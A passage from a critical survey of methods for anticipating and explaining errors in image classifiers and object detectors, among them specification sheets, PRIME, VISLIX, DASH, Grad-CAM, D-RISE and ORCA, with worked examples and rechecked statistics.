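2. Sort the mistakes into provisional groups with similar attributes.
3. For each group, fit a formula that separates its mistakes from the correctly classified pictures.
4. Move each mistake to the group whose formula gives it the highest score, fit the formulas again, and repeat until the groups settle. This took 3.6 rounds on average.
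5. Describe each group by the attributes that remain in its formula.

The formula is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_1 x_1 + … + w_M x_M)))

x_m is 1 if the picture has attribute m and −1 if it doesn't, and w_m is the weight of that attribute. Suppose "bangs" has a weight of 1.5, "male" has a weight of −1 and all other weights are zero. A woman with bangs gets a sum of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92 of belonging to the group of mistakes, while a man without bangs gets a sum of −2.5 and a probability of 0.08.

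A formula with 73 weights would be useless as a description, so the fitting procedure charges for every weight. It chooses the weights that maximise

(fit to the data) − α (|w_1| + … + |w_M|)

If an attribute barely improves the fit, the penalty outweighs the improvement and the attribute's weight drops to exactly zero. Statisticians call this kind of regression sparse. A larger α leaves fewer attributes, which makes the description shorter. One of the resulting entries for animals reads "is small, has pads, and is not strong".

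### How well the sheets predicted errors

Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh, in *Supplementary Material for Towards Transparent Systems*, scored the sheets by simulating a user who recognises every attribute correctly and ignores the classifier whenever a picture matches an entry. A longer sheet catches more errors but leaves the user with fewer answers, the same trade-off as between risk and coverage. The accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over all levels of use, was 61.8% for faces and 47.8% for animals, compared with 55.2% and 39.3% if the user ignored pictures at random.

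A perfect sheet would have reached 87.8% and 75.8%, so the actual sheets achieved between a fifth and a quarter of the possible improvement. The simulated user made no mistakes in reading them, so the shortfall comes from the sheets. Each entry summarises features that a group of errors tends to share, but many correctly classified pictures have those features too.

Bansal and colleagues also built an automatic warning that combined 21 sheets with the classifier's own confidence. They measured precision, the share of flagged pictures that the classifier had actually got wrong, and averaged it over different shares of errors caught. For faces, the combination scored 0.68 and confidence alone scored 0.64. For animals, both scored 0.77, although the combination did slightly better on a second measure. The sheets therefore added some information to the confidence score, but not much for animals.

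Bansal and colleagues then tested whether people without training could follow the entries. They took 24 entries for faces and 24 for animals, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether pictures fitted the descriptions. The majority vote of ten workers was right 85.4% of the time for faces and 74.0% for animals, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the claim that lay people can understand the sheets, but it doesn't show that they can use them to anticipate errors, because the workers judged whether a picture matched a description, not whether the classifier would fail on it. The figures also come from pooled votes, so they don't show how accurate a single user would be.

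A careful user following a whole sheet might make 77 checks on one photograph, because the face sheets had 11 entries on average, with about seven attributes each. Arranging the entries as a tree reduced this to about ten entries with four attributes each.

### Finding groups of errors in an embedding space

Marking attributes by hand is slow, so many researchers use a vision-language model such as CLIP instead. CLIP converts pictures and sentences into embeddings and places each picture close to sentences that describe it. A program can therefore group the misclassified pictures by their embeddings and find the sentence nearest to each group. DOMINO (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) works roughly this way.

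Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, named the task Language-Based Error Explainability and proposed a version that needs no correct labels. It splits pictures into easy and hard ones by the model's confidence, groups each set by embedding, and pairs every hard group with the most similar easy group. It then picks three sentences that fit the hard group from a prepared list. There are four variants of this last step. Three favour sentences that fit the hard group better than its easy partner, to isolate what makes the pictures hard. The fourth takes the sentences that fit the hard group best.

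Csurka and colleagues also devised a way to test whether such sentences are true. A sentence counts as a failure mode only if the model's average performance on the pictures the sentence describes is lower than the model's overall average by a set margin. They tried 148 sentences on a network that labels the pixels of street scenes. It was trained on clear daytime pictures of European cities, and one of the test sets showed streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

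On that collection, "taken at night" was a real failure mode, but the three variants that compare hard and easy groups missed it because the nearest easy groups also contained night pictures. All four variants returned "taken in a foggy weather", which described the pictures correctly but did not count as a failure mode. Csurka and colleagues regard this as a mild error, since performance in fog fell only slightly short of the margin. Still, a driver who relied on the three comparing variants would have been wary of fog but not of darkness.

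Splitting the pictures by confidence also puts the network's confident mistakes in the easy set, so the version without labels is least suited to finding silent failures. When Csurka and colleagues split the pictures by measured performance instead, the comparing variants found "taken at night" but missed some sentences they had found before, such as "with motion blur".

### PRIME, step by step

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, argue against grouping images by embedding as a first step. DOMINO's descriptions of a classifier's errors on foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking", and one for cats was "a photo of the tehsil leader". They suspected that the groups themselves were incoherent, so they compared distances between CLIP embeddings in a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 marked attributes. Two portraits that shared at least five attributes were farther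 apart than two random portraits 34% of the time.

PRIME reverses the order by naming things first and looking for errors afterwards.

1. A tagging program lists what it recognises in each picture, such as "grass", "zoo" or "walking".
2. For each class, PRIME collects the tags and discards the rare ones, which leaves about 100.
3. It forms every combination of up to four tags and finds the pictures that have all of them.
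4. It keeps a combination if at least 30 pictures match and the model's accuracy on them is at least 30 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.
5. It drops the combination if any tag is superfluous. Removing a tag must raise accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair, 5 for a triple and 2.5 for a set of four.
6. The class name and the remaining tags form the description.

Rezaei and colleagues applied PRIME to a classifier of 17 kinds of animal. Its accuracy on apes was 86.2%, but it did badly on black apes hanging from branches. On pictures that PRIME had not used in its search, the accuracy for each combination of these tags was as follows.

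| Tags in the picture | Accuracy on apes |
|---|---|
| black | 73.2% |
| hang | 70.1% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| hang, branch | 56.3% |
| hang, black | 56.3% |
| branch, black | 54.7% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.2% |

No single tag reveals how bad the combination is, so a method that tests one concept at a time would understate the problem.

The search covered 88,400 pictures and produced 132 failure modes in under five minutes. With 100 tags, there are about four million combinations of up to four tags for each class. Most match too few pictures to qualify, but among so many combinations, some groups of 30 pictures will have low accuracy by chance. A fair test therefore requires new pictures, and on these, 86% of the failure modes still lowered accuracy by at least 25 points. The average drop for combinations of three tags was 26.8 points, somewhat less than the 30 points required in the search,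 as expected if a few were selected partly by chance.

PRIME also did better than DOMINO on three automatic measures of how closely and specifically the descriptions fit the pictures. A vision-language model calculated these scores, so they are weaker evidence than human judgements would be.

The classifier's accuracy on cats was 89.6% overall, but only 50.0% on cat pictures tagged "zoo" and 28.6% on those tagged both "tiger" and "walk". A reader can't tell from these tags whether the pictures show striped pets or mislabeled tigers. Rezaei and colleagues warn that a tag such as "white" may describe the background rather than the animal. The tagging program also makes mistakes; in a check of 100 butterfly pictures, about 87% of its tags were right, and it found about 82% of the tags that applied. The published list also contains entries that don't fit the stated rules, such as "hide" with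 "stand" for cats, where accuracy is 82.5%, only seven points below the class as a whole.

### What developers do, and a tool for them

Few of these methods seem to have reached the people who build vision systems. In *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would handle a scenario involving a faulty model. The practitioners searched for failures in widely different ways and often depended on colleagues' help. They overlooked some types of failure and generally did not use relevant tools from research. A specification sheet that such a team wrote by hand would probably miss the same types of failure.

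*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets developers explore an object detector's errors. For each missed object or false detection, the tool cuts out the box and a larger region around it, computes embeddings of both, and groups errors whose embeddings are close together. LLaVA, a vision-language model, then answers preset questions about the cut-outs, such as whether something blocks the view. GPT-3.5, a language model that receives only the answers, generates up to ten further questions and then a possible cause for each error. Finally, it condenses the possible causes for each group into one explanation.

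One of the four test detectors looked for dogs. On the validation pictures it found 541 dogs, missed 64 and produced 165 incorrect detections. VISLIX sorted these errors into seven groups. Three engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance examined them and quickly saw that the detector confused dogs with other animals, such as sheep and cows. Two of them noticed that when a person played with a dog, the person often hid part of the animal and the detector drew the box badly. Zhang's imagined user had no idea when the detector would mistake one animal for another, but a user who had read this finding would have a reason to doubt a "dog" box in a field of sheep.

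Another explanation wrongly attributed a group of the dog detector's errors to "mistaking objects or elements in the scene", such as towels and pillows, for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that towels and pillows hid parts of real dogs, so the detector found only the rest. Most of the proposals for single errors were sound and mentioned both the partial detection and the towels, but GPT-3.5 apparently connected the two wrongly when it summarised the proposals. A group of the chair detector's errors involved tiny boxes, but the explanation attributed them to fabric, spheres and wigs. Adding the relative size of the box to the instructions did not solve the problem.

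Yan and colleagues marked clearly incorrect explanations of single errors in red in their supplement. VISLIX discards the least typical proposals before summarising a group, which removes some of the nonsensical ones. One discarded proposal for a car error describes a sunny day with "a dark nighttime lighting condition". Even so, in 65% of cases the experts agreed that the explanations of groups were correct, while in 21% they were neutral and in 14% they disagreed. Some also found the explanations superficial.

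### DASH and the search for absent objects

A test set can reveal only failures on the kinds of image it contains, so *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches a collection of billions of web images for one type of error. In this error, a vision-language model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard.

For each object, DASH starts from 50 search queries. In one version, a language model writes descriptions of scenes that might mislead the target model. In the other, an image generator turns these descriptions into pictures, and an optimisation procedure alters each picture to reduce the loss

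L = −log p(yes) − log(1 − d)

Here p(yes) is the probability that the target model answers "yes", and d is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. The loss is low only if the model reports a leopard and the detector finds none. Without the second term, the procedure could lower the loss by adding a leopard to the picture.

DASH then retrieves real images that resemble each query. It keeps those that mislead the target model when the detector's confidence is very low, and looks for more images like them. If many of these also mislead the model, the error is systematic. Across 380 objects and three target models, DASH found about 950,000 such images in more than 19,000 clusters.

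Some clusters are easy to understand, such as mountainsides on which PaliGemma, one of the target models, wrongly detected a ptarmigan, a bird that lives there. Others are baffling, such as pictures of beads in which PaliGemma detected leopards, perhaps because jewellers sell "leopard beads". A version of LLaVA-NeXT detected a dam in pictures of waterfalls, but also in pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. Searching with the language model's descriptions found only waterfalls and other water. Searching with the optimised pictures found the frogs and feet, so the search had to use the target model itself to find errors that a person or a language model would not have guessed.

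To check the automatic filter, Augustin and colleagues inspected ten images for each object from one of the PaliGemma searches. The object was present in 5.2% of these images and the case was unclear in 7.8%, which leaves 87% as clear errors. Wrongly counted errors were more common on POPE, an established test of the same fault, where 25.5% of PaliGemma's 137 apparent errors were on pictures that did contain the object.

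The failures carried over to some models far more than to others. On average, the images misled one model built on CLIP 60% of the time, the largest Qwen2-VL model 18% and Llama 3.2-VL 11%. Models that were misled less often also tended to miss more objects that were present, so part of their advantage came from answering "no" more readily. Augustin and colleagues built a harder test, with hand-checked labels, from images that misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. On pictures without the object, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" 76.7% of the time and PaliGemma 2 40.9%. None of these models is current, and the transfer rates suggest that a list of one model's failures is a poor predictor of its successor's.

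The clusters contain only pictures the model got wrong, so a cluster of 50 bead pictures doesn't show how often the model labels beads as a leopard. To measure that rate, a user has to run the model on a fresh sample of bead pictures and count how many it labels as leopards.

### What a list leaves out

Each of these methods can describe only failures that its vocabulary and images cover. A specification sheet can't mention motion blur if nobody listed blur as an attribute, and Csurka and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of sentences may omit unexpected causes. PRIME depends on tags from a program that recognizes everyday scenes, so it is less useful for medical images. Bansal and colleagues say that their method can predict only what appeared in its training data.

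Grouping by embedding avoids a fixed vocabulary but can still miss a failure. One of the experts exploring VISLIX's map of a person detector's errors noticed a dense patch that the program had not marked as a group. It contained pictures of people with horses. He made it a group and found that only 32% of the detections in it were correct.

One answer is to search more widely and let people add their own suspicions, as DASH and VISLIX do in different ways. Augustin and colleagues concede that even a search on the scale of DASH cannot be exhaustive. Bansal and colleagues argue that an incomplete list is still better than none, because testing reveals plenty of failure modes that users don't know about. This is a fair defence as long as users understand that the list is incomplete. A user who assumes that any picture not covered by the list is safe may be worse off than a cautious user with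 no list.

### Checking whether a description is true

The mistaken account of towels and pillows reads as well as a correct one. Yan and colleagues cite *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, as evidence that human experts who interpret groups of errors may also reach inconsistent or biased explanations.

Anyone with labelled pictures can test a description of a failure mode without looking inside the network. To test the claim that a classifier fails on black apes hanging from branches, a sceptic can collect new pictures of such apes and measure the classifier's accuracy on them, as Rezaei and colleagues did. Bansal and colleagues add that a description needn't identify the cause. If errors regularly occur on pictures of people with bangs, a warning about bangs is useful even if heavy make-up causes the errors. But the cause matters to a developer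 who wants to repair the model, and to a user who pins back their bangs to avoid the error.

A test of a suspected failure mode needs enough pictures and has to count successes as fairly as failures. One expert using VISLIX wondered whether snow harmed the car detector and searched the recorded errors for snowy scenes. He selected 5 false detections and 8 missed cars, for which VISLIX calculated a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. These figures imply only three correct detections (3/8 and 3/11). VISLIX had selected those three by how close their embeddings were to those of the errors, not by searching all the correct detections for snow. The detector may well do badly in snow, but a few pictures chosen this way are weak evidence of that.

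### Correct answers inside a failure mode

Even an accurate description of a failure mode gives only a rough warning about a single picture. The classifier that PRIME examined was still right on 41% of the black apes hanging from branches, so a user who rejects all these answers loses about four correct ones for every six errors avoided. Zhang and colleagues' risk-averse metric implies that rejecting them is worthwhile once an error does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For cats in zoos, where half the answers are right, an error has to do at least as much harm as a correct answer does good.

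The number of errors outside the list matters just as much. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 cat pictures wrong, and its list of failure modes matches 80 pictures, 40 of them errors. A user who follows the list doubts 40 correct answers and still receives 60 errors without warning. The error rate on the remaining pictures falls from 10% to 6.5%. Rezaei and colleagues do not report what share of all errors their 132 failure modes cover, because it depends on the data and the chosen thresholds. Their results therefore don't allow the same calculation for PRIME.

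Defenders can reply that rejection is only one use of a warning. A user can move to better light, ask a colleague or look at the picture again, and little is lost if the answer was right after all. Developers can also use the list to reduce the errors themselves. Yan and colleagues trained their person detector for one more round on pictures resembling eight groups of errors, and its overall score, mean average precision, rose from 0.754 to about 0.785. Another round on the ordinary training pictures lowered it to 0.727. When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on images found by DASH, its accuracy on their harder test rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, with small losses on some other tasks. After such training, someone has to check the list again, since the old entries may no longer be accurate.

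The length of the list is a harder problem. PRIME's 132 failure modes for 17 classes come to about eight per class, which a regular user might learn, but nobody will learn 19,000 clusters. A developer can keep only the worst entries, but then more errors will come without warning. Alternatively, the developer can have a program compare each picture with the full list, as Bansal and colleagues did with their 21 sheets. The user then depends on an alarm again, although this one could name the matching entry, much like the brief reasons that Hecker and colleagues wanted to give drivers.

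## The view that the model should show its reasons

A classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as the sofa under a cat, can still give the right label. Defenders of explanations want the user to see that the label came from the sofa. A user who knows this has reason to doubt the next "cat" label in a living room, even if the classifier has never made an error there. Failure predictors and lists of failure modes are built from past mistakes, whereas an explanation could expose a fault behind a correct answer.

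Selvaraju and colleagues hold this view. They add that once a model is much better than people, as programs already were at chess, its explanations could teach people to make better decisions. The view requires that an explanation reflect the computation behind the answer, and that a person who sees it draw the right conclusion about the next picture.

### Grad-CAM

The most common way to explain a vision model's output is with a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most affected that output. Selvaraju and colleagues' Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for each class.

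1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16 each is a grid of 14 by 14 numbers.
2. Choose a class c and compute the gradient of its logit y_c for every cell of every map. The gradient is the rate at which the logit would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map.
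4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

For feature map A_k with Z cells, the weight and the heatmap are

α_k = (1/Z) × sum over cells (i, j) of ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

L_c = max(0, α_1 A_1 + α_2 A_2 + … + α_K A_K)

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its patterns tend to correspond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and its grid still records where they are, which the later layers do not.

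Suppose a picture has a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the network has only two feature maps of four cells each. Map 1 responds to pointed ears and map 2 to long muzzles. If the gradients of the "cat" logit over map 1 are 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the weight of map 1 for "cat" is their average, 0.5. Suppose the weight of map 2 for "cat" is −0.2, because a long muzzle counts against a cat, and the weights for "dog" are −0.3 for map 1 and 0.4 for map 2.

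| Part of the picture | Map 1 | Map 2 | Sum for "cat" | "Cat" heatmap | Sum for "dog" | "Dog" heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The top left cell for "cat" is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.0. Both heatmaps combine the same two feature maps, but with different weights. Negative totals probably belong to other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept them, the heatmaps sometimes spread beyond the object.

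Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, and it leaves the network unchanged. An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks of a particular design. Engineers had to alter and retrain other networks before using it, which raised VGG-16's error rate by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM also works for any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture.

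The heatmaps are coarse, so one for "tiger cat" can mark the cat without showing whether the stripes mattered. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that assigns a value to every pixel but gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". The product, called Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog.

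A heatmap shows which part of the image the classifier relied on, but not what it relied on there. If a classifier labels a Pomeranian "cat" because of its fluffy fur, the heatmap covers the Pomeranian, just as it would cover a cat that was labelled correctly. A user can therefore spot a classifier that relies on sofas to identify cats, but not one that relies on the texture of fur, and the cue-conflict experiments suggest that reliance on texture is common.

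Researchers often grade heatmaps by whether they mark the object. Selvaraju and colleagues made a heatmap for the network's first guess on each ImageNet picture and drew a box around the brightest region. They counted a success if the class was right and the box fitted the object. Their method, Grad-CAM, failed on 56.5% of pictures, and an older gradient method failed on 61.1%. Much of this failure came from wrong classes, since the network misclassified 30.4% of the pictures. But the grading also assumes that the network used the object to choose the class. If it used something else in the picture, such as a sofa, an accurate heatmap would mark the sofa and fail the test.

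### D-RISE and the errors of object detectors

Grad-CAM works less well on detectors. Zhao and Chan (2023) point out in *ODAM* that when a detector finds several people and a user asks about one of them, Grad-CAM highlights them all. It averages the gradients over a whole feature map, which discards the information about which person they belong to. Their method, ODAM, keeps a separate, slightly smoothed weight for every cell of the map and takes about two milliseconds to explain one box.

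*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proposes D-RISE, a gradient-free method that hides random parts of the picture and records how the detector's output changes.

1. Choose a target, meaning a box and a class to explain.
2. Make about 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, where every cell has an even chance of being visible, and the program then enlarges it to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount.
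3. Run the detector on the picture under each mask.
4. Find the candidate box most similar to the target, and use its similarity as the weight of that mask.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up.

The similarity of a candidate to the target is

similarity = IoU of the boxes × cosine of the class probabilities × objectness

with the last factor left out for detectors that give no such score. Because the factors multiply, a candidate in the right place with the wrong class gets a low weight, and so does one with the right class in the wrong place.

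If the target is a box labeled "cat", the best candidate under a mask that leaves the cat's face visible might have an IoU of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.9, which gives a weight of 0.72. Under a mask that hides the face, the values might be 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a weight of 0.2. Over thousands of masks, those that show the face mostly get large weights, so the face is bright in the total.

D-RISE took 70 seconds per picture with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, which is acceptable for a developer studying errors but too slow for a driver. However, it needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it can explain the outputs of a detector whose parameters are secret.

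D-RISE can also be applied to errors, because the target need not be a box that the detector produced. When a detector missed a backpack, Petsiuk and colleagues used the annotator's box as the target, and the heatmap highlighted the straps. They infer that the detector had picked up useful features and probably lost the backpack at a later step, such as the removal of duplicates. A heatmap with no relevant bright region would suggest that the detector had never learned the features.

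When a detector misplaced a box, researchers compared the heatmap for its box with the one for the correct box. In one picture, the heatmaps differed at the handle of an umbrella, which had stretched the box. The researchers made the same comparison for wrong labels and found that the surroundings of a television had led the detector to label it a microwave.

All three analyses start from a correct box that a person has to supply, and someone who already knows where the missed backpack is doesn't need a warning about it. Petsiuk and colleagues describe their analysis of errors as retrospective, but they also used D-RISE in a way that could help people foresee errors. They cropped, aligned and averaged the heatmaps for every detection of a class. The average for sinks was bright above the sink, where the tap usually is, although the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. A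 user who knows this can expect the detector to have trouble with a sink whose tap is out of view.

They tested the idea by planting a fault. They put a blue dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training pictures, then trained YOLOv3 on them. On unmarked test pictures, the detector's score for hydrants dropped by about 11% in relative terms. When they moved the dot around, the detector reported a hydrant in an empty patch of background and labelled a real hydrant a bottle. The average heatmap for hydrants had a bright spot in the top left corner, so a developer could have suspected the fault before seeing either error.

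The same experiment shows that heatmaps can be interpreted in more than one way. In their figure caption, Petsiuk and colleagues attribute both errors to the dot, but in the main text they say the model chose the "bottle" label because the tops of hydrants and bottles look alike.

Single regions can also be the wrong unit of explanation, because a detector may need two regions together. In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) start from a blank picture and restore one patch at a time, each time choosing the patch that, combined with those already restored, brings the output closest to the target. In one example, where a detector labelled a dog a bird, their method highlighted the sky as the cause, whereas D-RISE produced a noisy map.

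They also trained a detector on pictures, 70% of which had a square marker beside the object. For an aeroplane it detected, D-RISE highlighted only the marker, while their method highlighted both the marker and the aeroplane. Someone who saw only the D-RISE map could wrongly conclude that the detector ignored aeroplanes.

### ORCA's reasons in words

An explanation in words can name the evidence as well as locate it. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) presents ORCA, a method that bases both its answer and its confidence score on visual features that people have names for. ORCA uses CLIP to compare pictures with phrases.

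1. For each class, collect K short descriptions of how it looks, such as "humps on back" for a camel. For a small set of classes, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for suggestions and picked ten by hand.
2. Measure how well the picture matches every description of every class.
3. Keep the K best matches overall.
4. Output the class with the most descriptions among them. The confidence is the share of the K places that this class holds.

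In a second version, higher places count for more. The place with rank value r, which runs from K for the best match down to 1, gets the weight

w = log(1 + r) / (log(1 + K) + log(K) + … + log(2))

With K = 5, the weights are about 0.27, 0.24, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11. If "cat" descriptions rank first, second and fourth and "dog" descriptions rank third and fifth, the simple confidence in "cat" is 0.6 and the weighted confidence is 0.68. If an answer is sound, nearly all the ranked descriptions should be of one class.

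In one example, the usual method labelled a picture of a ship and a road as an automobile with high confidence. ORCA's ten best matches included "road vehicle" and "four wheels", which belong to automobiles, and "cargo area" and "trailer", which belong to trucks. Because the matches were split between two classes, ORCA's confidence was much lower. A user who sees "four wheels" beside a picture of a ship can also tell that something is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the error to the road.

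ORCA raised an alarm in this example only because the road matched descriptions of two wrong classes. If the road had matched only descriptions of automobiles, the confidence in "automobile" would have been high. The example also shows that a match with "four wheels" doesn't mean CLIP found any wheels.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how many wrong answers still pass when the threshold keeps 95% of the right ones. These are the results for a CLIP model built on a vision transformer, using the version of ORCA that did better on each collection.

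| Collection | Plain softmax score | ORCA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 58.7% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 72.9% | 69.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures, 10 classes) | 80.2% | 71.3% |

ORCA let fewer errors through on all four collections, but most errors still passed. It classified 63% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, so in 1,000 pictures it would make about 370 errors, of which about 256 would reach the user without a warning. Part of the gain comes from the descriptions. An earlier method that averages the matches for each class let 71.3% of errors through on ImageNet, so ORCA's ranking accounts for only about two points of the gain of nearly four.

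On CIFAR-10, ORCA's better version at the 95% setting sorted right answers from wrong ones slightly less well overall than the softmax score, with an AUROC of 87.3% against 88.9%. On a second satellite collection, one version of ORCA improved on the softmax score and the other let through about six points more errors. An engineer would have to test both on labelled pictures before choosing.

### A red dot on the cats

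The claim that explanations can separate sound answers from lucky ones has to be tested on correct answers. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*. They trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some on ordinary pictures and some on pictures in which every cat had a red dot at the top right. A classifier trained on the dotted pictures can identify cats by the dot.

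The researchers automated the inspection of heatmaps. For each picture, a program computed a heatmap and blacked out the regions with low values. It multiplied every pixel by

M = 1 / (1 + exp(α(β − v)))

where v is the heatmap's value at that pixel, between 0 and 1. With α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with v = 0.6 keeps 99% of its brightness, and one with v = 0.2 keeps less than 1%. A vision-language model then received the remaining part of the picture with the classifier's label, and scored from 0 to 5 how well the visible part justified the label. If a classifier relied on the dot, most of the cat would be black and the score low.

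For each classifier, the researchers took 20 pictures from the training set and calculated the share with either a wrong label or a low score. They report a correlation of −0.70 between this share and the type of training, and conclude that a classifier with a larger share is more likely to have learned from marked cats. They do not state which type of training gets the higher number, and the sign depends on this, so a negative correlation does not necessarily contradict their conclusion. The share averaged 28.7% for normally trained classifiers and 49.5% for those trained with the dot, which supports the conclusion.

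The classifiers trained with the dot labelled 97.6% of these pictures correctly, so their accuracy would hardly have revealed the fault. The low scores came almost entirely from correct answers with poor support in the picture. This is good evidence that heatmaps contain information about a fault that has not yet caused errors.

It is weaker evidence about any single classifier, because each is judged on only 20 pictures. On average, the scorer flags about six of them for a normal classifier and ten for a biased one. Suppose that it flags each picture independently at those rates, and that a developer rejects every classifier with eight or more flagged pictures. The developer would reject about one normal classifier in five and accept about one biased classifier in seven. More pictures per classifier would reduce both errors.

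The scorer was also imperfect. On a separate set of 200 pictures, its scores correlated with the researchers' at 0.50 to 0.64, depending on the model and settings, while the researchers' scores correlated with one another at 0.71. More than a quarter of the normal classifiers' answers counted as poorly supported although all of them were right, so a user who treated each low score as a warning about that picture would have doubted many correct answers.

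### Two heatmaps of one factory part

In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used heatmaps to flag individual errors by networks that sort pictures of manufactured surfaces into "defect" and "no defect". The dangerous error is a missed defect, when the network passes a faulty part. Dong and colleagues wanted an alarm for parts that the network had passed with high confidence.

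Researchers compared Grad-CAM with FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from all layers and gives nearly the same heatmap whichever class the user asks about. FullGrad tends to highlight anything that stands out from the background. When the model misses a defect, FullGrad and Grad-CAM for the class "defect" both highlight it, so the two heatmaps overlap. A sound part has no defect to highlight, so the overlap is small.

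To measure this, the program turns each heatmap into a region by keeping only its bright pixels, and then computes

ΔIoU = IoU("defect" region, FullGrad region) − IoU("no defect" region, FullGrad region)

where the "defect" and "no defect" regions come from Grad-CAM. If the first overlap is 0.6 and the second 0.1, the difference is 0.5. Dong and colleagues flagged a part when the difference was above 0.2.

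They also tried a stronger variant that changes the picture slightly before drawing the heatmaps. It takes two small steps, each in the direction that most increases the "defect" logit, to make a faint defect easier to detect. They tested both alarms on a standard VGG-16 network and on a version with an added attention module, which learns to emphasise some features and places over others. The test set had 894 sound parts and 110 defective ones.

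| Network | Alarm | Missed defects caught | Sound parts wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 | 13% |
| Standard | Two heatmaps | 10 of 19 | 64 | 14% |
| Standard | Two heatmaps, altered picture | 17 of 19 | 468 | 4% |
| With attention | Two heatmaps | 10 of 14 | 118 | 8% |
| With attention | Two heatmaps, altered picture | 14 of 14 | 631 | 2% |

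Dong and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that confidence cannot reveal the network's errors. The comparison is uneven, because the confidence alarm flagged only 15 parts and the heatmap alarm flagged 74. The two alarms were right about equally often. A fair test would raise the confidence threshold until the confidence alarm flagged 64 sound parts, as the heatmap alarm did, and then count how many of the network's missed defects it caught. The heatmap alarm might still catch more, but these figures don't show whether it would.

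The last row is the basis for the paper's claim that the method can reach 100% recall, meaning that no defect gets through. The network had passed 895 parts, of which 881 were sound and 14 were defective. The alarm flagged 645 of them, including all 14 defects, and left 250 sound parts unflagged. Flagging 645 parts at random would have caught about 10 of the defects. Inspecting all 895 by hand would take about 40% more work than inspecting the flagged parts, and would need no heatmaps. Fourteen defects are also too few to show that the alarm will catch every defect, since an alarm that misses one in five would still catch all 14 about one time in twenty.

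Dong and colleagues were not the first to propose a criterion for determining when a model's output may be wrong, although they write that, to the best of their knowledge, they were. ALERT did this in 2014 from the image alone, and the specification sheets of the same year had an automatic version that flagged doubtful outputs. Their conclusion makes a narrower claim, that they are the first to judge reliability from a model's internal workings, but the 2019 monitor had already searched a detector's feature maps for missed traffic signs. Their comparison of a class-specific heatmap with a general one may well be new.

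In this system, a program reduces the heatmaps to one number and compares it with a threshold, so nobody has to look at them. This makes the method closer to a failure predictor than to an explanation. The results suggest that gradients carry some information about errors, but the experiments don't test whether an inspector who saw the heatmaps would notice the defects.

### Whether heatmaps depend on what the network learned

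A heatmap can look convincing and have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without any training. Its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Someone who sees a crisp outline of a bird may take it as proof that the network recognised the bird, although the outline comes from the photograph.

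Adebayo and colleagues tested several heatmap methods in two ways. First, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until none were left. Second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training pictures, so it did no better than guessing on new pictures. A heatmap that stays the same after either change cannot explain what the original network had learned.

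A two-pixel model shows why methods differ. If the output is y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the pixels, the gradient map is (w_1, w_2), which changes whenever the parameters do. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which gives (w_1 x_1, w_2 x_2). A black pixel has the value 0, so its entry is 0 whatever the parameters are. For an image of a white digit on a black background, such a map traces the digit's shape even if the network is untrained.

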